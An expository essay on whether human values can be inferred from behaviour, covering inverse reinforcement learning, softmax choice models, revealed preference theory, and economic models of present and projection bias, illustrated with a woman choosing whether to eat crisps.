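# Can human values be inferred from behaviour when people's choices and evaluations diverge?

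## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and what people may be said to value

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from what they do. Given a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver chose or the films a subscriber watched, a program assigns the possible outcomes numerical scores under which that behaviour would make sense. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases in much the same way. All these methods must assume some link between wanting and doing, and that assumption often fails in ordinary life, as when people snack out of habit, shop in a bad mood, put off the gym or buy things because of a false label.

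A woman has a bag of crisps in front of her one evening. The state is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, such as the crisps, her hunger and the time. She has two actions, eating the crisps or leaving them, and each leads to a new state that depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that specifies what she does in each state, or how likely she is to take each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) these numbers represent what she wants. The value of eating the crisps is the immediate reward from the salt and crunch plus the expected rewards of everything that follows, usually discounted for delay. If she sleeps badly after salty food, the sum includes the effect of the bad night.

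Someone who knows the reward function and how actions change the state can compute which policy brings the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this planning problem. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching machines skills by example and for finding out what natural systems are optimising. Two of their three algorithms need the complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of recorded episodes. Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, they chose among them by a rule of thumb, favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

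Inferring rewards is harder than copying behaviour, but a planner can use a reward function to work out what to do when circumstances change, whereas a copied policy is then of little use. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe Google Maps as the largest published application that they know of. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

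### Turning a frequency into a preference

Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and an optimal chooser in the same state does the same thing every time, barring ties. The woman does not. Suppose that on evenings when the crisps are there she eats them 73% of the time. To make sense of the 73%, researchers need a decision model, meaning an assumed link from a person's values to their behaviour, mistakes included. The usual starting point is softmax choice (Boltzmann rationality is another name for it), on which people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially in the difference in value:

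P(a) = exp(β·v(a)) / Σ exp(β·v(b)), with the sum running over every available option b

Here v(a) is the value of option a, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she comes closer to someone who always takes the best option. With two options only the difference counts, so with Δ for the value of eating minus the value of leaving, the formula becomes

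P(eat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

and solving for the difference gives

βΔ = ln(P(eat) / P(leave)) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

If she had eaten the crisps half the time, the inferred advantage would have been 0, and at 95% it would have been about 3. This number has no natural unit because her choices fix only the product of β and Δ. An advantage of 1 with β at 1 predicts the same choices as an advantage of 10 with β at 0.1, so researchers usually set β to a constant.

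Records of real choices are often short, and it then makes more sense to keep several candidate reward functions and update the odds between them, as Ramachandran and Amir did in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an observer sets β to 1 and gives even odds to two hypotheses, that eating the crisps is better by 1 and that leaving them is better by 1. Each evening that she eats the crisps multiplies the odds on "eating is better" by e, about 2.7, and each evening that she abstains divides them by e. After seven evenings with crisps and three without, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

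Rawat and Rust trace one justification for the softmax formula to economists' models of the 1970s and 1980s. In those models the woman always takes the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that affects which option is best, such as a late lunch or a sore tooth. If the unseen part follows a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, her choice probabilities match softmax exactly. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the same formula for someone who settles for good enough. Among all patterns of choice that reach a given average reward, softmax is the one that makes the fewest further assumptions. The two derivations give the same probabilities but explain differently the 27% of evenings when she leaves the crisps alone. In the economists' models, leaving them was the best option on those evenings, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' account it was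 slightly worse but good enough.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) identifies a further limit of softmax choice, which describes someone who fails to optimise a fixed reward rather than someone who is still finding out what they like. The paper therefore has to assume separately that the learner's estimates converge on the true reward over time.

On any of these readings, the option she chooses more than half the time is inferred to be the better one, whatever positive value β takes. Yet when a friend asks her on a quiet afternoon, the woman says that on reflection she would rather not eat the crisps. If she is right, Δ is negative, and the softmax model predicts that she eats them on fewer than half of her evenings. She eats them more often than that, so either she is mistaken about what she prefers or the model does not describe how she chooses.

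This matters when a machine acts on preferences inferred from behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen by tracking what its owner eats. The owner had been limiting temptation by buying a few small bags of crisps and no large ones. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of those, and the owner ends up eating a lot more than they want to. The pantry predicts what the owner will eat fairly well, and more data would improve its predictions. But more data would not bring it closer to what the owner wants unless someone also supplied an account of how wanting leads to eating.

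Many chatbots depend on the same inference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function to thousands of these picks, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard equation, which is the two-option formula with responses in place of crisps. If raters pick one response over another 73% of the time, its score is about 1 higher. Jeon and colleagues show that learning from demonstrations differs only in the set of options, since a person demonstrating a task chooses among all the actions available to them, while a rater chooses between two responses. If β is fixed, a pick by a rater who falls for a fluent wrong answer affects the scores as much as a pick by a careful rater.

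### What the number might stand for

If we say that the woman really wants one thing but does another, "wants" could mean several things. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a "preference" may be a disposition to choose, a liking or an overall judgement, and that the mathematics is the same for all three. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, similarly divides everyday talk of preference into enjoying one thing more than another, judging it better, favouring it (as an admissions rule may favour some applicants) and simply choosing it. A useful general term is evaluative attitude, a state of counting something as good, worthwhile or preferable, which may or may not guide what the person does. The sofa example involves at least four such attitudes, as well as the woman's welfare,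 which is not an attitude.

The most obvious thing people may be said to value is what they desire in the moment, such as more food from an open bag. Another is enjoyment, the pleasure of eating it. The two usually rise and fall together, but *wanting* and *liking* depend on different processes in the brain. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the clearest case of their separation, since the craving stays extreme long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure. *Nuts, Energy Balance and Body Weight* makes the same distinction for food. In a milder case, people finish a large bag of food after their enjoyment has faded. Economists similarly distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* illustrates the difference with people who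 decide to have a cigarette and would be better off without it.

A preference can also be all-things-considered, which Hausman calls a total comparative evaluation. The woman ranks eating the food against leaving it by every consideration she thinks relevant, such as taste, health, the waste of an open bag and the day she has had. Hausman thinks this is what economists mostly mean by preference, and what they should mean, a view he defended again in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024). He also holds that such a ranking determines choice unless the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Ranking options this way is demanding and leaves more room for mistakes than reporting what tastes nicer.

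Reflective judgement is what she would say she prefers after calm and informed thought. It can differ from the ranking she makes at nine in the evening, because by then she is tired and has not looked at the salt content. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "preferences" in a similar sense, to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously.

Welfare is how well her life goes for her, and she can be mistaken about that even when she reflects calmly. She may have an exaggerated fear of salt, for example, when the crisps are a harmless pleasure at the end of a hard day. She would then judge on reflection that she shouldn't eat them, even though eating them would, if anything, be good for her. Some philosophers tie welfare to preferences, but usually to refined ones. Few defend the claim that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, according to the Stanford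 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

So she may crave the whole bag one evening, enjoy a third of it, decide that after such a day she may as well eat it, regret it the next afternoon, and be no worse off. The value of 1 inferred from her choices could be a fair measure of the craving. Whether it measures anything else depends on how her other attitudes influence her eating.

### Where choices and values part

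There are four main ways for the act to come loose from what she values:

- Bias is a systematic error in judging or weighing options, as when tonight's taste counts for far more than tomorrow's discomfort although she would have ranked them the other way a week ahead.
- Mood changes what appeals to her for a while: relaxed, she says she wants healthy food, and under stress she reaches for the crisps.
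- Deception gives her false grounds for a choice, for example a packet that promises half the fat and does not deliver it.
- Automatic behaviour is action with little or no deliberation, such as a hand that goes back to the bag during a film.

The AI researcher Owain Evans told Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, that he thought telling biases from values in general was difficult and perhaps impossible. He gave the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a friend's last-minute offer of a party. This could be a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. Evans thought IRL might cope with a predictable pattern, such as habitually planning early mornings and then staying in bed. Acting automatically is not in itself a sign of bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that quick responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar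 surroundings, where people have had plenty of practice.

Researchers and philosophers have given four answers to whether an observer can work out what the woman values from what she does. The first, which follows the economists' practice of revealed preference, takes choices as the standard. She eats the crisps, so she prefers them, whatever she says on a quiet afternoon. The second is that her values can be recovered if the model of her decisions includes the mistakes she really makes instead of random noise. The third is that behaviour alone is not enough, because different combinations of values and mistakes would produce the same behaviour. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a mistake or as a plausible value. The fourth is that there is no single ranking to recover, because she forms her preferences as each occasion requires,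 from reasons and values that may not fit into one ranking.

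## The view that choices are the standard

Economists made choice their standard of preference in the twentieth century largely because they had no way to measure utility. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces this approach to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, an American economist who wanted to remove anything unobservable from the theory of demand. Samuelson replaced utility with conditions on purchases. The best known is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another must never buy the second when she can afford the first.

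Suppose the woman with the crisps spends £8 a week on crisps and apples. In the first week crisps cost £1 a bag and apples £2, and in the second week the prices are the other way round. If she buys two bags of crisps and three of apples, then three of crisps and two of apples, she breaks the axiom, because each week she passed over the other week's basket although it would have cost her only £7. If she buys four of crisps and two of apples, then two and four, she keeps it, because each basket would have cost £10 in the other week. Her purchases then fit a utility function. With c bags of crisps and a bags of apples, one that works is

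U = the smaller of c + 2a and 2c + a

Both of her baskets score 8, and nothing she could have bought for £8 in either week scores more.

With more goods and more weeks, she must also avoid longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that conditions of this kind imply everything utility theory had implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of purchases that meets these conditions. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict others.

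A shopper who passes the test buys as if she were maximising something, which could be enjoyment or the satisfaction of a craving. She can pass just as easily if she regrets every bag she buys.

### Economics without the mind

Some economists do not see this as a defect. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made the most uncompromising case for this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011). Their opponents wanted to accept or reject economic models on physiological and psychological evidence, and to judge welfare by what makes people happy instead of by the utility that governs their choices. Gul and Pesendorfer accepted that economists could take ideas for models from psychology, but objected to using facts about the brain to test those models.

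Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, divide the position into three claims: economists should test their theories only against people's choices; two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

The second claim implies that two economists can describe the woman's motives differently without disagreeing, at least as economists, if they predict the same eating at every price and packet size. One might hold that she loves salt, and the other that she cares more about her health but has a weak will. The claim also removes the worry that an observer might misread what she really wants, because on Gul and Pesendorfer's view there are no wants in economics beyond the pattern in her choices. They judge welfare by choices too, and would assess an institution by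 asking whether some alternative could give one person an outcome they would choose over the present one without giving anyone else an outcome they would reject in favour of it.

Dietrich and List reply that the evidence available to any science can change. Physicists now detect many particles they once could not observe, and economists may likewise learn to use verbal reports or physiological measurements. They add that a theory can be about something other than its evidence, as when archaeologists use broken pots to study how people lived. But they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics should not become brain science, since a belief or a preference is a different kind of thing from the neural process underlying it.

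The reply seems right about what theories can be about. It does less to undermine the everyday practice of relying on choices, because an economist can grant that the woman has a mind and still doubt that anyone has a better way to learn about it than by observing what she chooses.

### Choice also depends on belief

A more practical difficulty is that people choose according to what they believe about their options. Beck describes Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. Similarly, when the woman buys the packet that falsely promises half the fat, her purchase reveals a preference for lower-fat crisps, which the packet does not contain.

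The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen observed in 1977 that "preferred" can mean either what someone chooses or what makes them better off. These can differ, for example when a false label leads someone to buy a product that makes them worse off. Hausman thinks neither definition captures how economists use the word. In his view, preferences cause choices only in combination with beliefs, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed.

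The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts part of this. Her paper *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) argues that economists need a "limited mentalism", in which beliefs enter only into the description of the options. According to Beck, she requires the description to fit what the person believes about the options and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. On this view, Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream, and the woman chose reduced-fat crisps. A preference is still only a pattern of choice among options described in this way.

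In return, Thoma says, economists can treat the psychology of choice as a black box. Their theory does not have to change whenever psychologists revise their account of how people decide, and it applies however decisions are made. Hausman concedes that if preferences are mental states, committees and robots without minds cannot have them, whereas a definition based on choice covers both.

He still rejects the proposal, using an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather go to Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. On Thoma's account the two have chosen different things, but an observer watching them walk in would see no difference. The proposal therefore loses the observability that made choice data attractive. Hausman adds that past choices often predict new ones only through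 preferences over things nobody chooses individually. For example, a vote in the last election helps to predict a vote between two other candidates in the next one only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities the voter prefers.

Beck objects to Thoma's second condition, arguing that the features that would change a person's choice are the features the person cares about, so an economist who looks for them is already studying motives. This argument seems hasty, because an economist could change the label in half the shops and compare sales without a theory of why shoppers dislike fat. But the economist would still have to know whether shoppers read and believed the label.

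Critics also complain that revealed preferences explain nothing. If preferring crisps is the same thing as choosing them, "she chose them because she preferred them" is circular. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers that an explanation can bring many separate choices under one pattern without naming a cause. That helps to defend the economists' vocabulary, but it does not resolve Sam's case, because an observer would fit her spoonful to the wrong pattern until somebody found out what she thought she was eating.

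### Why choices make good evidence

The practical case for relying on choices is that they are the best available evidence of what people prefer, even if preferences consist of more than choices. A person who buys crisps gives up money that could have gone on something else, whereas a person who says "I prefer apples" in a survey gives up nothing. Shops, phones and websites also record choices in enormous numbers. And an observer who goes by people's choices does not have to decide whether crisps are good for them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that economists who separate "true" utility from the utility behind choice must either make paternalistic judgements or find some other measure of well-being. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties of its own.

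Rawat and Rust give an example from tax policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not tell from past sales what a cut would do. So they inferred Danes' preferences from how people owned and traded cars under the high tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, judged by those inferred preferences, while bringing in more revenue and reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

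The Google Maps system applies the same reasoning to routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues used nearly all of their 360 million parameters as adjustments for individual stretches of road. They compared the result with a simpler system that picked the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The simpler system matched the driver's exact route on about 43% of car trips worldwide, and the fitted rewards raised this to about 50%, a relative improvement of 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which the team could test only in some regions, the improvement was 24%.

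The "route quality" in the 16 to 24% figure therefore means agreement with the routes people took. It would also go up if the system learned a bad habit that many drivers share.

In this setting, though, what people do is probably close to what they want. Every trip has a destination, so the main goal is plain, and the road map shows nearly all the options. The average car trip in the data lasted about 13 minutes, so a driver who picks a slow road suffers the delay almost at once and can try another the next day. Temptation also plays little part, unlike in the case of the woman with the crisps, who gets the pleasure immediately and the bad night later. Drivers' preferences also carry over well to new trips, since someone who avoids steep hills on the way to work will probably avoid them on the way to the airport.

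Even here some of the rewards are not preferences. In Nottingham the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program gave that stretch a large positive reward. The reward corrects an error in the map and need not mean that drivers like the road. The difference is unimportant for predicting routes, but it would matter to a town planner who read the rewards as a list of what residents like.

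The engineers also had to decide which behaviour to trust. They removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS signals or were unusually long, and they relied on specialists with years of experience curating route data. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will still not reflect what users really prefer. All the drivers had navigation switched on, so some were presumably following the app's suggestions. The best results came from assuming that drivers compare routes fully over the next ten steps and more roughly after that, which is already a simple model of human limits.

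### When choices conflict

The consistency axioms help little when a person's choices contradict each other, as the woman's do. Bernheim and Rangel extended the choice-based approach to such cases without bringing in hidden preferences. They describe each decision by its options and its *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect the person's choice but should not affect someone else's judgement of which option is better. Examples are the time of the decision, the default option, and an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand.

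To tell an ancillary condition from a feature of the option, they suggest imagining someone else choosing for the person. A car's colour is a feature of the option because it stays the same whoever chooses. The fact that the person is choosing at nine in the evening is ancillary because it no longer applies once someone else makes the choice. Hunger counts as a feature of the options because it changes what eating is like, so crisps on an empty stomach are a different option from crisps after dinner.

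With the decisions sorted in this way, the ranking takes one rule:

x P* y if, in every decision where both x and y are available, the person never chooses y.

Bernheim and Rangel say that "x is unambiguously chosen over y" when the person never chooses y while x is available. The person need not always choose x, since they may choose a third option. The relation can leave many pairs unranked, but it never forms a cycle. Suppose that crisps rank above nuts, nuts above apples and apples above crisps. If all three are available, the person has to choose one of them. Whichever they choose, one of the other two ranks above it, which implies that they would never choose it when both are available. At least one of the three rankings must therefore be false.

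P* is also consistent with every choice the analyst admits as evidence. If a person picks an option from a set under any of the admitted conditions, P* ranks no other option in that set above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks more pairs than any other relation with this property, so an economist who wants a fuller ranking must contradict some of the person's choices.

On a day when the woman will be moderately hungry in the evening, she has two options, crisps tonight or no crisps tonight. If she decides at nine o'clock, with the bag in front of her, she eats them. But if she has the chance at three in the afternoon to give the bag to a neighbour, so that she can't eat them that night, she does. (Telling a friend that she would rather not eat them is not enough, because only choices count.) She has chosen each option while the other was available, so P* ranks neither above the other.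 P* also ignores how often she chooses each option. Softmax choice turned her 73% into an advantage of 1 for eating, but under P* a single abstention on an otherwise identical evening means that eating the crisps can't be ranked above not eating them.

The same is true of a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but buys none when there are thirty. P* ranks neither strawberry nor no jam above the other, so either can be defended as the shopper's best option. P* also gives no grounds for condemning the smart pantry. Its owner ate a lot when the pantry supplied large bags but limited themselves to a little when they did their own shopping, so neither amount ranks above the other.

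How much this matters depends on how badly the choices conflict. If the most the woman would pay for a bag varies from £1.00 to £1.10 depending on an arbitrary number, buying still ranks above not buying at any price below £1.00, and below it at any price above £1.10. The ranking is unclear only between those prices. Bernheim and Rangel show more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as such inconsistencies shrink. It works well for people who are nearly consistent, but gives very little guidance about someone who decides one way every afternoon and the other way every evening.

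An analyst can get a sharper ranking by discarding suspect choices, such as those made when the chooser was confused or manipulated. Without the purchases that depended on the false fat label, the woman's remaining choices between brands may agree. But her afternoon and evening choices involve no false information. If the analyst discards the evening choices, leaving the crisps ranks above eating them, but discarding the afternoon choices instead reverses the ranking if she eats the crisps on every remaining evening.

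Bernheim and Rangel give arguments for trusting either the earlier or the later of two conflicting choices. Some people would trust the earlier one, because making it in advance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one, because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from afar. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns alone cannot settle which to trust. They ask economists who discard choices to say so openly and, where possible, to justify it by objective criteria. Many people would defend eating crisps at nine in the evening, so discarding that choice is harder to justify than Google's engineers' decision to discard trips with loops, which few drivers would defend.

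## The view that values can be recovered by modelling people's mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither eating the crisps nor leaving them above the other, because the woman gives the crisps away at three in the afternoon and eats them at nine in the evening. Researchers who model people's mistakes treat this reversal as useful evidence because it follows a regular pattern. Anyone who knows the size of a regular distortion can correct for it, just as a cook whose oven runs 20 degrees hot sets the dial 20 degrees low. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) reports that economists increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

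### Subtracting a known bias

The woman's reversal looks like present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A simple model multiplies the value of everything that happens later by a factor between 0 and 1, which economists call β. This β is different from the rationality parameter of softmax choice, which stays at 1 in this example. Let u be the pleasure of eating the crisps and c the harm from the bad night that follows, and let leaving them uneaten be worth 0. Suppose a researcher has records of her choices in three situations.

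| Situation | How often she takes the crisps | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps that taste the same but do not disturb her sleep | 95% | 3 | u = 3 |
| Ordinary crisps in front of her | 73% | 1 | u − βc = 1 |
| Ordinary crisps, ordered today for tomorrow evening | 38% | −0.5 | β(u − c) = −0.5 |

When she orders for tomorrow, the pleasure and the cost both lie in the future, so β multiplies both. The evening choices give βc = 2. Putting that and u = 3 into the last equation gives 3β − 2 = −0.5, so β = 0.5 and c = 4. With the future given full weight, eating the crisps is worth u − c = −1, whereas an observer who looked only at her evening choices would have put it at +1.

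The result assumes that she chooses with equal care in all three situations and that the harmless crisps taste the same. It does not require the rationality parameter to be 1, since any other constant would scale u and c by the same factor and leave β at 0.5.

These numbers describe how she weighs tonight against tomorrow. Treating −1 as what she really values adds the normative assumption that halving the later cost is a mistake and not part of what she cares about. Someone who defends evening pleasures could accept every number in the table and still say that she should eat the crisps. The model also can't overrule her advance choices. Since β is positive, her long-run valuation, u − c, always has the same sign as β(u − c), which determines what she chooses a day ahead. The model therefore brings an economist no closer than Bernheim and Rangel's rule did to knowing which of the two choices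 to trust.

Researchers can avoid imposing an answer by letting people identify their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report which general rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When people's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the experimenters let them reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. This is good evidence that the original choices were mistakes by the choosers' own standards. Such evidence would be harder to get in the crisps example, because the woman might endorse one rule in the afternoon and another in the evening.

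### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

The calculation depended on present bias being the right explanation. In practice, an observer has to infer a person's mistakes and wants together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) showed how to do this with Bayesian inference. The updating is the same kind that gave odds of 55 to 1 after ten evenings with crisps, but each hypothesis now describes a whole decision-maker: what they value, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future, how noisily they choose, and whether they foresee their own temptations.

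Their decision-makers divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the discounting. Suppose k = 1 and each step is a day. A payment of $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100 instead. A *naive* person does not foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

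Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid of streets containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The other branch was slightly nearer, so her route fits neither a plan to eat at the café nor a plan to buy doughnuts. The likely explanations are that she chooses very noisily or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when she passed the shop.

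Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated and keeping away from temptation. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have been heading there, not knowing it was closed. In that case the program spreads probability over both explanations. It also links her beliefs to her values, since a strong liking for noodles explains her route only if she thought the noodle shop was open.

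The result most relevant to the crisps concerns a person observed on three trips, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model without present bias implies that this person prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and a higher probability if very noisy choice is assumed to be less likely from the start. So the option someone chooses most often need not be the one with the highest inferred value.

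### Do people draw the same inferences?

Evans and colleagues had no record of what Alice and Beth "really" wanted, so they compared their program with human judges. They told 120 people that the diner knew the area and had gone to the café before. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who were not given this background, wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for a particular shop. The three kinds of explanation they used most were also the three that the program scored highest.

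In the three-trip case, 54% of 50 judges thought that the diner preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the program's confidence of 0.59. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a share of people is not a degree of confidence, and because 54%, with a margin of error of 7 points, is hard to tell from an even split. The experiments show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation and ignorance, but not that they agree much about what the diner preferred.

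Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews one influential account, in which people do this by roughly inverting a model of how others plan. Human judges would then be a natural but imperfect standard for a program that does the same, because people can start from wrong assumptions about each other. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), players chose between two ways of splitting a payoff with someone else, while other players predicted their choices. The predictors updated much as a Bayesian observer would, and models of this kind fitted them better than over 15,000 alternatives that sorted choosers into fixed types. Yet the predictors began by expecting choosers to mind being behind more than being ahead, whereas the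 choosers' decisions indicated the reverse.

The same research shows that the results depend heavily on which motives a model includes. Stanley and colleagues point out that if the equation has no term for altruism, concern for others appears in the results as dislike of inequality. A stable estimate may therefore still be mislabelled. Similarly, Evans and colleagues' program can find only the mistakes that somebody has written into it.

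### Mistakes that choices reveal

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that some mistakes show up in choices as clearly as preferences do. Their claim is a reply to the objection an economist may raise that a theory of mistakes can explain anything, since either eating the crisps or leaving them could be called a lapse. They propose starting with choices where the person's aim is obvious, usually getting more money, and treating them as bets that show what the person believes. The economist compares these beliefs with the facts and, if they differ, looks for a theory of the error that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

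They illustrate the method with a fair coin. A woman can bet on tails, which gives her a 45% chance of winning a dollar if tails comes up, or on heads, which gives her a 55% chance if heads comes up. After six heads in a row, she bets on tails. If she cares only about winning, she must believe that tails has a probability above 55%. After six tails, she makes the opposite error. It is much more natural to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that the other side is "due", than by an enjoyment of betting on a change.

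Once the economist has found the error, it can help to reveal what the woman prefers. Suppose that after six heads the same woman asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. She is assigning blueberries to the outcome she wrongly thinks is more likely, so her choices show that she prefers blueberries, even though she gets huckleberries half the time. An economist who insisted that she was rational and merely liked betting on changes could not infer which berry she prefers.

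Mistakes about one's own future are harder to identify. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who bets a small sum that she will exercise, would commit herself to exercising if she could, and then watches television every time. Her choices show that she overestimates her self-control. But if she watches television only 75% of the time, the bet may not be a mistake, since she could be using it as an incentive to exercise. The woman who eats the crisps on 73% of evenings is a similar case, and Kőszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to infer beliefs from bets in such cases.

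They also describe *projection bias*, people's tendency to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones. A hungry person bets that they will order a full meal next week, and someone who has just eaten bets that they will order a starter, although what each orders will depend on how hungry they are then. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts offered real money for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although both groups were buying for the same future situation and knew it well.

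Projection bias creates a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer values by correcting for mistakes, because it can produce the same reversal as present bias but require the opposite correction. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a pregnant woman plans to give birth without anaesthetic, then asks for it in labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she could not imagine the pain beforehand (projection bias), but her earlier choice is the better guide if she lacked the self-control to carry out a considered plan (present bias).

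The records in the table also fit both readings. Suppose the woman has no present bias but, when the crisps are a day away, imagines only a fraction α of the pleasure. The equations become u = 3, u − c = 1 and αu − c = −0.5, which give c = 2 and α = 0.5. This model fits her choices exactly as well as the previous one, but under it eating the crisps is worth +1.

Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can treat this like any other choice between rival theories, by looking for a case where the predictions differ. If she projects her present tastes, she will order more crisps for tomorrow when she is hungry today, even if she will be equally hungry tomorrow either way. Present bias alone would not make her do that. More data can therefore decide between these two theories, though a third may fit the new data as well.

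Economists who judge people's welfare by their choices must still make assumptions, even if they don't talk about mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, show that even a perfectly rational person's choices do not reveal which situations are best for that person. Someone might be happier in a house without sweets but never throw them out, because doing so would feel like an admission of weakness. This person behaves exactly like someone who is glad to have sweets around. An economist who takes keeping the sweets as proof that the person is better off with them must assume that happiness does not depend on how the options came to be limited. Observing choices cannot confirm this assumption, though it is often reasonable.

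### When mistakes carry information

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person's values can be easier to infer from behaviour than a rational person's. They used simulations because nobody has independent access to a real person's true reward function, so an experimenter with a wrong theory of that person's biases would never find out. Their simulated people computed the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The researchers then distorted one part of that computation at a time to produce optimism, short-sightedness, an illusion of control and other biases.

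In small random environments, biased behaviour could reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did when the correct bias was built into the inference. This was true for at least one setting of every type of bias tested except a distorted response to gains and losses.

A driving simulation shows how short-sighted planning can reveal what a driver values. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars, however much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges, unless they care a great deal about speed, in which case they go off the road to overtake. An observer who started with four possible reward functions learned almost nothing from watching the far-sighted driver, but learned about as much from the short-sighted one as they would from ruling out two of the four.

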